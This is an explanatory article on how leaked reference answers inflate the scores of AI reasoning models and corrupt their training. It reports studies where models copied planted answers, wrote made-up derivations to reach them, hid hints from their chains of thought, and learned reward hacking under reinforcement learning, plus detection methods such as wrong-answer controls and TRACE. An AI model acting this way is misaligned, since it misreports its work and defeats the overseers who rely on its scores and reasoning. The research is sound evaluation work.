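# Leaked reference answers in the training and testing of AI reasoning models

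## What a reference answer is and how it can reach the model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers usually measure its mathematical ability by giving it problems with known answers and counting how often its final answer matches the known one. Papers call the known answer the reference answer, gold answer or ground truth, and sometimes a full worked solution comes with it. Developers use the same comparison in training, rewarding the model when the answers match.

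In both uses, people assume that the model doesn't have the reference answer, but sometimes it does. A leaked answer is one that appears in the prompt, in the text the model learned from, or on a web page that the model can open during the test. A model with a leaked answer can write a plausible derivation that reaches the right result without having solved the problem. People generally want a test to measure unaided accuracy, the share of problems a model solves when no reference answer can reach it. Leaked answers make the reported score differ from unaided accuracy.

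### From problem to mark

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students that AI researchers also use as a standard test. The first problem of the 2025 contest is to find the sum of all integer bases b > 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, a wiki page on Art of Problem Solving, gives four short solutions, all of which use the fact that b + 7 must divide 56. This is because 17 in base b equals b + 7, and 97 in base b equals 9b + 7, or 9(b + 7) − 56. The divisors of 56 above 7 are 8, 14, 28 and 56, which give b = 1, 7, 21 and 49. Only 21 and 49 exceed 9, so the answer is 21 + 49 = 70.

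A model receives the problem as text, plus a line of instruction. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that a program can find easily). The text the model writes before the box is its chain of thought. One eight-billion-parameter model used 3,702 tokens, or word fragments, on this question, and a version trained to reason more concisely used 947. Both models put 70 in the box and were marked correct.

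The grader is the program, person or other model that scores the response. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, describes a typical program. It extracts the contents of the box, converts them into a symbolic expression and checks whether that expression equals the reference answer, so the grader needs access to that answer. Without the conversion, a literal text match would mark "70" wrong when the contest's answer key has "070". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls literal matching "simple but brittle" for this reason. The problem is worse where answers are fractions or radicals, as in the February 2026 problems of the university-run HMMT contest, so *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, counts any mathematically equivalent form as correct.

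All of this is final-answer scoring, so the derivation doesn't affect the score. Suppose a response to the AIME question said that the valid bases are 30 and 40. That is false (37 does not divide 277), but 30 + 40 = 70, so the response would score the same as a flawless one. Under the contest rules on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, with no partial credit and no penalty for errors. A blind guess therefore succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so guessing can't raise a score much, but a leak of only two or three digits can.

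### The same match as a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares its final answer with the reference answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, sums up the idea as "check the destination, skip the path". The method is appealing because nobody has to write out worked solutions for the model to copy.

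*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the formal version. The training set consists of pairs (x, a), a problem and its reference answer. The model, with parameters θ, samples a response y from its distribution π_θ(y | x), and a reward r(y, a) records whether the response agrees with a. Training adjusts θ to maximise the average of r(y, a). The model conditions only on x, so a enters only through the reward. If a leaks into the prompt, the model samples from π_θ(y | x, a) instead and can maximise the same objective by copying a.

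*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes how the mark is turned into an update. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The training program subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and every response gets the same small reward for correct formatting, a right response scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. That score applies to every step in the response, good or bad. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. Training the first version, R1-Zero, this way raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a response that makes up its reasoning gets the same credit as one that derives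 the answer, if both end the same way.

### Distillation

Developers can also train a student model to imitate a teacher, which is called distillation. In the simplest form, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek made a family of smaller models this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that those built on the Qwen2.5 models learned from roughly 800,000 samples curated with R1. The student can instead learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In on-policy distillation, it does this on responses it wrote itself. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a variant that doesn't need a stronger teacher. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but the teacher copy is given privileged information, which is material that the student never sees.

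Reference answers often enter training when solutions are produced for a student model to copy. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample chains of thought, keep those that end in the correct answer, and fine-tune on them. When no sampled chain reaches the correct answer, a common fix is to show the model the answer and ask for a chain that arrives at it. Chains produced this way are called answer-conditioned, while those written without seeing the answer are called answer-blind. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps correct chains of both kinds.

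### Routes to the model

A reference answer can reach the model most directly through the prompt, for example in a stray metadata field. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer before each question, disguised as a problem ID, and trained models on these prompts with reinforcement learning. They chose this over an openly labelled answer because they expected real leaks to be implicit too.

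Training data is harder to inspect. It is contaminated if it contains test problems or their answers. Contest problems are especially exposed because teachers, students and hobbyists post them with solutions. Using new problems only partly prevents contamination. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and found similar problems for 8 of them. One of the 8 is the question about bases. A user of the website Quora had already asked in which bases essentially the same division leaves no remainder. The researchers judged that the matches were mostly among the easier problems and did not change the overall results.

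A reference answer can also reach the model by a less obvious route, through a teacher's context. In the self-distillation set-ups that *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) reviews, the teacher's privileged information is typically a verified solution, which the student never reads. Training pushes the student, token by token, towards the words to which a model with the solution in its context would give high probability. Developers arrange this on purpose, so "leak" may sound harsh, but the student is learning from probabilities that it could not produce on its own at test time.

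A reference answer can also reach the model through tools. An agent, meaning a model that can act as well as write, may search the web, query a database, read a memory store or take messages from other agents during the test. The wiki page with the four solutions is public, so an agent that opens it has the answer, 70, and four derivations, even if its training data contained none of this.

### Derivation, rationalisation, recall

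A model can arrive at a correct final answer in different ways. It may derive the answer through its reasoning steps. It may start from the answer and write steps to fit, which is rationalisation. Or it may recall or guess the answer, whatever text it writes around it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) distinguishes derivation from rationalisation as most people would: in ordinary reasoning the answer emerges from the chain, whereas a rationalised chain explains a conclusion fixed beforehand.

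These categories overlap. Recall concerns where an answer came from and rationalisation concerns how the text was produced, so a model that remembers 70 from a web page and then writes an argument about divisors of 56 has done both. Guessing is also a matter of degree. A model that tries every base up to 100 and adds up those that work will get 70 without showing that no larger base works. Balunovic and colleagues count such enumeration among the weaknesses of final-answer tests, though it is surely closer to solving the problem than copying is.

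Researchers at the AI company Anthropic observed some of the differences inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported them in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the user supplied an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. In an example from the technical account, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user suggested 4 as the result, and the model reported a cosine of 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The researchers could move the output away from 0.8 by suppressing the internal features involved. They note that their method misses part of the computation, so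 finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that none took place.

### The wrong-answer control

Few people can inspect a model's internals in this way, and doing so for thousands of responses would take anyone a lot of work. The usual substitute is a wrong-answer control, in which the experimenter replaces the true answer with a false one and checks whether the model follows it. When the Anthropic researchers tried this on the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number, but on the square-root problem the model still gave 8 as the root of 64, after some second-guessing.

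Wang and colleagues call replacing the leaked answer with a false one a stricter test than removing it. Suppose a model copies any answer it finds but can also solve the AIME question when it has to. If the 70 is removed, the model solves the problem, gets 70 again, and seems never to have relied on the leak. If the 70 is replaced with 58, the model copies the false answer and boxes 58. The false value also makes copying easier to identify, because a model that fails after a removal might have failed for any number of reasons, while one that returns the planted number has shown that it used the leak.

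Removing a leaked answer also changes more than one thing, because the prompt or search results lose the whole item that contained it. To address this, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested agents on each question with no added source, with a source containing the correct answer, and with an otherwise matching source containing a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length. The questions covered general knowledge from Wikipedia articles, not mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 72.0% of the time with no added source, 83.3% with the correct answer and 64.3% with the wrong one, so the gain depended on the answer in the source. But the wrong answer also lowered the success rate below the no-source level, and Luo and Peng note that the difference between the correct and wrong conditions therefore combines the help from one with the harm from the other. Estimating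 how much a leak inflates a score still requires a comparison with the no-source condition.

### How much a leak can inflate a score

Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. The following is an illustration and not a fit to any data. Let p be a model's unaided accuracy, e the share of test items whose answer is reachable, and u the chance that the model uses a reachable answer on an item it would otherwise get wrong. The model solves a fraction p regardless. Of the remaining 1 − p, it picks up a fraction e·u through the leak. Measured accuracy is therefore

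M = p + e·u·(1 − p).

With p = 0.40, e = 0.3 and u = 0.8, M is 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.544. A better model with p = 0.50 scores 0.62 on the same test. The leak inflates both scores, but it inflates the weaker model's more because that model had more failures to correct. The true gap of 10 points therefore shrinks to 7.6. In general, if e and u are the same for two models, the leak multiplies the gap between them by 1 − e·u, here 0.76, so it can narrow the gap but can't reverse the ranking.

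The ranking depends on that condition. If the better model used reachable answers only 20% of the time, it would score 0.53, below the weaker model's 0.544. The formula also treats reachability as independent of difficulty. The weaker model's score would stay at 0.40 if the reachable answers were all on problems it solves anyway, and would rise to 0.64 if they were all on problems it fails. Balunovic and colleagues found that the near-copies of AIME problems were mostly of easier problems, which suggests a score towards the low end, at least for strong models. The formula also assumes that a leaked answer never lowers the score, which requires, among other things, that the reference answer is correct.

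Luo and Peng's data provide a real case for comparison. Without an added source, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.0% and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 67.0%. When the correct answer was available on every question, the smaller model scored 83.9% and the larger 83.3%. Setting e to 1, the net gains correspond to a u of about 0.51 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger. If u had been 0.51 for both, the larger model would have stayed about 2.4 points ahead, but the observed difference was −0.6 points. The 95% interval around that difference runs from −5.2 to 4.1, so we can't tell from these data whether the two models used the answers to different degrees, or whether their order really changed.

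## Experiments that put the answer in the prompt

Researchers can find out how a model responds to a leaked answer by deliberately putting one in the prompt. In a hint experiment, they first ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint and record its choice. They then ask again with a hint that names one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. They count how often the model switches to the hinted option and, for those switches only, check the chain of thought for a statement that the hint influenced the answer.

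Suppose a model picks C at first and A after the hint, and its chain of thought gives reasons for A without mentioning the professor. The switch suggests that the hint changed the answer, but someone who read only the chain of thought would not know that. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. In these experiments, the faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

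Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts for hard reasoning tasks, either by arranging the example answers in a positional pattern or by crediting an answer to an authority. The bias systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned it in their explanations.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They took questions from MMLU, an exam across 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used six kinds of hint:

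- a remark from the user, who thinks the answer is X but would like to hear the model's view
- an earlier turn in the conversation, scripted so that the model has already answered X
- a black square that marks the right option in ten example questions and option X in the real one
- a block of metadata with an answer key that lists X
- a piece of grading code that accepts only X
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer is X, which it may use or not

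The metadata, the grading code and the unauthorised access resemble a leaked reference answer, while the scripted turn and the user's remark are closer to social pressure.

Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model worked out the answer itself.

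Chen and colleagues' measure corrects for chance. A model that gets the same question twice sometimes changes its answer by chance, and some of those changes land on the hinted option. The correction assumes that they are spread evenly across the options. In an invented example with four options per question, 100 answers switch from the original option to the hinted one, and 20 switch to one of the remaining two. That is 10 per remaining option, so about 10 of the 100 switches to the hinted option are probably due to chance. If 27 of the 100 chains of thought contain an acknowledgement of the hint, the raw rate is 27% and the corrected rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%.

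### Thirty models in July 2026

Anthropic later stopped using this kind of test. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models did, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In other cards, it called the test unworkable because the test relied on bad behaviour that recent models no longer regularly showed.

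A replication in July 2026 contradicted this. It tested ten Claude models and twenty others with all six hints, using the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and a set of MMLU questions (2,994 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 250 or 500 for the other models). A human designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them. The author was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were right.

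Every Claude model still followed hints, the newer ones less than the Claude models in the 2025 study but far more than the system cards implied. The kind of hint mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never deferred to a user's wrong opinion, but it followed a misplaced black square on 24% of the eligible questions, and a wrong answer in leaked grading code influenced it far more than any other hint. A developer who tested only for deference to the user could easily conclude that the model no longer followed hints. The twenty other models all followed wrong hints too, the GPT-5.6 and Gemini flash models most of all.

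All thirty models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones but admitted correct hints less often. The median gap in admission rates was about 34 percentage points. This makes real leaks harder to catch by reading the chain of thought, because reference answers are usually right. Many hint experiments plant only wrong answers, so their admission rates probably overstate how often a chain of thought would mention a real leak.

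There is less evidence on correct hints, though. A question counts only if the model's unaided answer differs from the hinted one, so a correct hint can be tested only on questions the model got wrong without a hint. For most models, that left 14 to 63 MMLU questions (Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 238) and 11 to 83 GPQA questions. Users also see only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning, so these models' admission rates are not directly comparable with those of older models.

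### Getting it right on the second try

Correct hints introduce a confound that wrong hints mostly avoid. A model that missed a question may get it right on a second attempt, even without a hint. If the hint names the right answer, this looks the same as the model using the hint without mentioning it. The correction for chance doesn't help much, because it assumes that changes unrelated to the hint are spread evenly across the options, but a capable model's second attempts tend to land on the correct one.

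The July 2026 replication checked for this by asking each missed question without a hint five times in total and dropping every question that the model answered correctly in any attempt. That removed about 41% of the data. Admission rates for correct hints rose for almost every model, and the median gap shrank from 34 points to 19, but the gap remained in all thirty models. So the confound accounted for a good part of the effect. Some of the confound may remain, because a question that a model solves on one attempt in ten still has a 59% chance of going unsolved in five attempts.

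Some of the remaining gap may come from the judge, the model that reads the chains of thought and decides whether they acknowledge the hint. Its instructions required a chain of thought both to mention the hint and to depend on it. When the hint is correct, a model can often find sound reasons for the answer, so the judge may decide that the model never needed the hint. When the replication counted any mention of the hint, the median gap was 21 points instead of 34, before any questions were dropped. An earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers found a gap in the same direction. Young reports that on 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

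### The choice of judge

The July 2026 runs did not replicate the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it acknowledged the hints in its chain of thought far more often. A second hosting provider gave the same results within noise, so a faulty copy of the model is an unlikely explanation. The higher rate of acknowledgement may be due to the choice of judge, since Claude Opus 4.8 identified many more acknowledgements than the older Claude 3 Opus did in the same transcripts, and the older judge's figure was close to the published one. Nobody has true labels to settle which judge is right. It is still unclear why R1 followed the hints less often.

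Young found the same problem in a larger test of 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with wrong hints of the same six kinds, worded more explicitly. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, or 29%. They acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of those switches, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025. The number of parameters a model uses per token barely predicted its acknowledgment rate.

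A second method found admissions in 82.6% of switches overall. It first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an admission, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods disagreed most about hints from a professor, where Sonnet found admissions in 53.9% of switches and the second method found them in 97.3%. Presumably many chains of thought mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if the professor's opinion had not influenced it.

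By Sonnet's count, models admitted the hints that resemble leaks more often than the social ones: 69.9% for the answer key in the metadata, 77.7% for the grading system and 79.4% for unauthorised access, against 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that training may have taught models to flag rule-breaking. But models mostly made these admissions in their reasoning rather than in their final responses. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

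Even if a judge caught every mention of the hint, it would still be unclear what a missing mention means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that models compute many things in parallel, and a step-by-step text has to leave most of them out. On this view, a chain of thought can omit the hint without misrepresenting the reasoning it does report. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that mentioning a hint would seldom help a model reach its answer. Open-source reasoning models often do mention it, but typically at the start, where they restate the main points of the prompt. The rate at which a model mentions hints may therefore depend partly on how it usually begins its chain of thought. I think this is a good objection to calling every unacknowledged switch to the hinted answer a deception, but a leaked answer inflates the score whether or not the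 text mentions it.

Counting how often a hint changes a model's answer requires no judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Without a hint, the models answered between 86 and 92 correctly. With a line stating the correct option, they answered 99 or 100 correctly. The gain was small because the models had so few errors left to fix. When the line named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. The wrong hints thus revealed a reliance on the hint that was barely visible when the hints were correct. ChatGPT and Gemini hardly ever mentioned the hint, while Claude did so in 51% of the wrong-hint cases. The hint was very blunt, however, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that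 a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to comply with it.

### From multiple choice to mathematics

A hint on a multiple-choice question supplies only a letter. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can often argue for any of them in general terms. In a contest problem, the working has to arrive at a particular number. Experiments on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and GPQA can therefore show that a model will take an answer from its prompt and which wordings make it do so, but not how many points a leak would add to a mathematics score or whether the model could write a convincing derivation of a leaked number.

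In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) used problems with free-form answers rather than multiple choice, including 100 problems from past AIME contests. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash either a correct or a wrong answer, in one of two framings. In one, a professor vouched for the answer. The other closely resembled an accidental leak, with the answer in a line marked as restricted data and a note reminding a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model.

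The accuracy figures cover only responses in the required format. Multiplying them by the number of valid responses gives the number of correct answers out of all 100 problems.

| Added to the AIME problem | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o correct, of 100 | Gemini accuracy | Gemini correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 17 | 68.5% | 50 |
| Correct answer, professor | 47.9% | 46 | 94.4% | 67 |
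| Correct answer, restricted line | 70.8% | 68 | 92.5% | 49 |
| Wrong answer, professor | 18.9% | 17 | 62.9% | 22 |
| Wrong answer, restricted line | 10.0% | 9 | 61.1% | 22 |

For GPT-4o, the leak quadrupled the score. If every answer is reachable, the formula for inflated scores gives GPT-4o about a 65% chance of using the answer on a problem it would otherwise have missed with the restricted line, and 37% with the professor. Its chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 3% and 4% of responses, respectively. Gemini's results are harder to interpret because far fewer of its responses came in the required format with the restricted line. Its accuracy seems to rise by 24 points, but the number of correct answers fell from 50 to 49, so the apparent gain may owe a lot to which responses dropped out.

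The wrong answers lowered accuracy less here than in the medical study, but GPT-4o had little accuracy to lose. Marioriyad and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the models repeated the false number, so copying could be more common than the drop suggests. Both models are also old, and a model that already solves nearly every AIME problem would gain far less from the same leak.

Hiding the answer in an arithmetic expression changed the models' behaviour. With a two-operator expression, GPT-4o reached only 25.5% on AIME. Gemini mentioned such expressions in 78% of its responses, although it had never mentioned the professor's plain number. A plausible reason is that a model has to evaluate an expression, which leaves a trace in the text, but can copy a bare number, the form in which most answer keys store their answers, without writing anything about it.

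Researchers who plant answers in mathematics problems have to choose between right and wrong ones, and either choice has a drawback. *CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints, and only on open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help. If the model then gives the hinted answer, it is unlikely to have reached it by a lucky guess or an ordinary error. The drawback of wrong hints is that they measure how a model treats false information, while a leak inflates a score by supplying true information.

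Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, chose correct hints because wrong ones would have made reliance too easy to detect. Without a hint, their models gave a randomly chosen wrong answer to arithmetic word problems less than 1% of the time, so a final answer that matched a wrong hint would show that the model had used it. With a correct hint, an observer has to work out whether the model solved the problem or took the answer from the hint. Their one-billion-parameter model initially made no use of correct hints, scoring 61.9% without them and 58.7% with them, so they fine-tuned it to exploit them. It then scored 59.5% without hints and 98.6% with them.

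On arithmetic problems, reading the reasoning helped identify when the model had relied on the supplied answer, because the written calculation often failed to match the final answer. It helped less on commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same option. Copied answers may therefore be easier to catch in mathematics than in multiple choice. However, the model was tiny, and its reasoning was just a few bare equations. A stronger model might adjust its working to fit the supplied answer.

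### Working backwards inside a model

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had reported 0.8 in a cosine problem to fit the user's suggested result of 4. To find out where the 0.8 came from, they drew an attribution graph, which maps how the model's internal features affect one another as it produces a given word. Features are patterns of activity that the researchers can match to recognisable concepts.

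One path began at the 4 in the user's suggestion. Another began at the 5, which appeared both in the question and in the model's statement that it would multiply by 5 next. The paths met in features that represent division by 5 and the result 4/5 = 0.8, and these features made the digit 8 more likely in the output. The model had used the suggested answer and its next step to choose an intermediate value that would give the suggested answer when multiplied by 5. When the researchers suppressed features along the path, later features weakened and the output moved away from 0.8, which is good evidence that the path caused the output and was not just active at the time.

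The graph shows the user's answer shaping a step that supposedly led to it. Hint experiments can't show this, because a model that switches to the hinted answer may have copied it and written filler around it, or the hint may have made it look harder at the problem. However, the graph evidence comes from a small number of hand-picked prompts, and the researchers had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. They also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because their method doesn't trace how attention patterns form.

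Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested more models with a simpler tool. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise when a model was rationalising a hinted option on multiple-choice questions. The probes could predict this before the model had written any of its reasoning, even in cases where the text showed little sign of it. This suggests that the hint had already influenced the model by then, though it doesn't prove that the model had settled on its answer.

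Models can also rationalise when no answer has been planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out before another, and the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one such question 25 times out of 25 and to its reverse 23 times out of 25, inventing different release dates to support its answers. The researchers also found that models reached some correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, through clearly illogical shortcuts that they did not acknowledge. An unjustified derivation is therefore not enough to show that an answer leaked.

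### Answers inside borrowed reasoning

An answer can also enter a prompt as part of another model's reasoning. Developers sometimes give a strong model's chain of thought to a weaker model, hoping it will benefit from the method. If the weaker model then answers correctly, it may have followed the reasoning or just copied the answer from the last line.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by splitting each chain of thought into ten segments and giving the receiving model the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The receiver had to answer at once in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other. For AIME problems, a program also recorded where the correct answer first appeared in the text as a standalone number.

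With complete chains of thought, the receivers came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger models' average accuracy on AIME, although the weakest receiver solved only 15.6% of the problems alone. When the receivers had to answer at once, the text served mainly as an answer key, and 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared. Four quite different receivers also improved at almost the same rate, which makes sense if they were all copying the same answer. When the receivers could continue reasoning, the text helped them solve the problems, and 88.11% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared.

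The 88% figure should be discounted somewhat because it appears to include problems that the receiver could have solved without help. Cheng and colleagues describe excluding those problems only for a later analysis of 494 partial chains of thought that had helped a receiver before the answer appeared. About 48% of these supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or division into cases, and 47% supplied concrete intermediate results. An intermediate result can come very close to a leak. In the AIME problem about number bases, a chain of thought that has found the bases 21 and 49 leaves the receiver only to add them, but a search for "70" would find nothing. The search can also wrongly detect the answer if the right number appears earlier as an unrelated intermediate value.

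The experiment also gives a reason to distrust agreement between models. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping the stronger model's reasoning as soon as all four receivers gave the same answer. On AIME, when the receivers had to answer immediately, 66.89% of these agreements came after the answer had appeared in the reasoning. Requiring the agreement to last for two consecutive segments improved accuracy, largely because it raised that share to 91.67%.

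*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) ranks 12 reasoning models by how useful their reasoning is to weaker models. Each model's score is the average accuracy of two small models when given partial chains of thought of increasing length. A model that stated its answer in the first sentence would score very well without explaining anything. To remove this leak, the researchers built a detector for the first appearance of the correct answer and recalculated the scores using only the portions before it.

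The correlation between the new and old rankings averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, so early answers had not produced most of the differences between models. However, a rank correlation does not measure how much the scores themselves changed. If removing the answers had cut every model's score by the same amount, the rankings would have stayed the same.

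## Reinforcement learning with the answer left in the prompt

Most of the models in the hint experiments had no special training in using hints and ignored many of them. Reinforcement learning can turn occasional copying into a habit, because a copied reference answer earns the full reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward through a flaw in the set-up instead of doing the task. The hacking is explicit if the chain of thought mentions the flaw, and implicit if the chain of thought reads like ordinary problem solving.

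Wang and colleagues studied the implicit kind by disguising the answer as a problem number. They selected hard problems from Big-Math, a large collection with checked answers, and used 24,379 for training and 1,498 for validation and analysis. A typical prompt began with "24." followed by a question about how many of the triangles formed by the corners of a cube are irregular, to which the answer is 24. The prompt also included an instruction for the model to solve the question by itself, without cheating.

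The choice of hard problems matters because the training program, like DeepSeek-R1's, scored each response relative to others for the same problem. Here, each response's score was its reward minus the average reward of the other four. If one response copies the number and gets a reward of 1, while four honest attempts fail and get 0, the copy scores +1 and each failure scores −0.25, so training strongly reinforces copying. If all five responses solve an easy problem honestly, each scores 0, and copying would not have raised the score.

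For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same task without the numbers. They counted a model as hacking once it earned more reward with the numbers than the second model earned without them. They used the wrong-answer control to label individual responses, counting a correct response as copied if the model failed when given a false number.

### From 48% to 6%

The model trained with the numbers learned to copy them, and it failed when the researchers removed or falsified them. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured this failure with the same set-up in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. The two groups share an author. After clean training, their base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, reached a "true accuracy" of 48.4% on 440 test problems. After training with the numbers, it reached only 5.7%, although it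 scored 67.9% when the correct number was in the prompt. Its true accuracy was still 30.5% ten steps into that training, so further training made the model worse at the real task while its reward went up.

True accuracy counts a response as correct only if it passes the wrong-answer control, so a model that copies any number it sees gets no credit, even for problems it could solve. The 5.7% may therefore understate the model's unaided accuracy, though its failures after the answer was removed from the prompt show that it also became worse at solving problems on its own. The test set contained only problems that a larger Qwen model could solve at least once in four attempts, so neither figure estimates accuracy on Big-Math as a whole.

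A model can also learn to use a leaked answer that is written as a calculation. In a further experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. With the plain answer, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took longer when it had to do one, two or three operations first, but eventually reached nearly the same reward.

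Developers also put help into training prompts on purpose. This need not have the same effect, because with partial help the model still has to solve part of the problem to earn the reward. If every response to a hard problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A hint can lead to a few correct responses. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second model to write such hints and penalises any hint that gives away the final answer or a key intermediate computation. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), models trained with partial hints that were gradually withdrawn averaged 62.6 on the tests, against 60.8 for models whose hints stayed fixed.

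### Derivations that arrive at the planted number

The model wrote full derivations for the answers it copied. One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf so that the two Chinese books stand together, the two English books stand together, and no two of the three mathematics books are adjacent. The answer is 48, because there are 2 orders for the pairs, 2 × 2 orders within them, and 3! = 6 ways to put the mathematics books into the three gaps. The model described the same plan, arranging the pairs first and then filling the gaps, but it wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, when that product is 96.

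In another problem, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight. It earns two carrots whenever it lands on a black square, pays one carrot per move, and may leave when it returns to its starting square. The planted answer, 0, is right, because a knight alternates between black and white squares and so lands on black exactly half the time. The model calculated earnings of 128 carrots and payments of 126, for a net result of 2, and argued that such a path was possible. It then concluded that the maximum was 0, saying that the horse always pays more than it earns. The researchers describe this as a kind of self-correction, in which the model changed its answer when its own result disagreed with the number in the prompt. It didn't do this when they removed the number.

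A careful reader can find both mistakes, but as with the Putnam shortcuts, a faulty derivation doesn't prove a leak. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also found that copying was harder to spot in the text of stronger models, whose derivations were better written.

### TRACE

The researchers adapted a test called early answering to find copying without relying on the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to tell whether a model depends on its chain of thought. They cut each chain after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model answer at once from what was left. If the answer matches the one the model gives after the full chain, the text they cut probably explains a conclusion the model had already reached.

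Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned this into a score for single responses, which they call TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It works as follows:

1. Cut the chain of thought at set percentages of its length.
2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately. The original prompt stays in place, with any leak it contains.
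3. Sample five answers at each cut and average their rewards.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the chain that was kept, and take the area under the curve.
5. Compare the area with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. A higher area counts as evidence of hacking.

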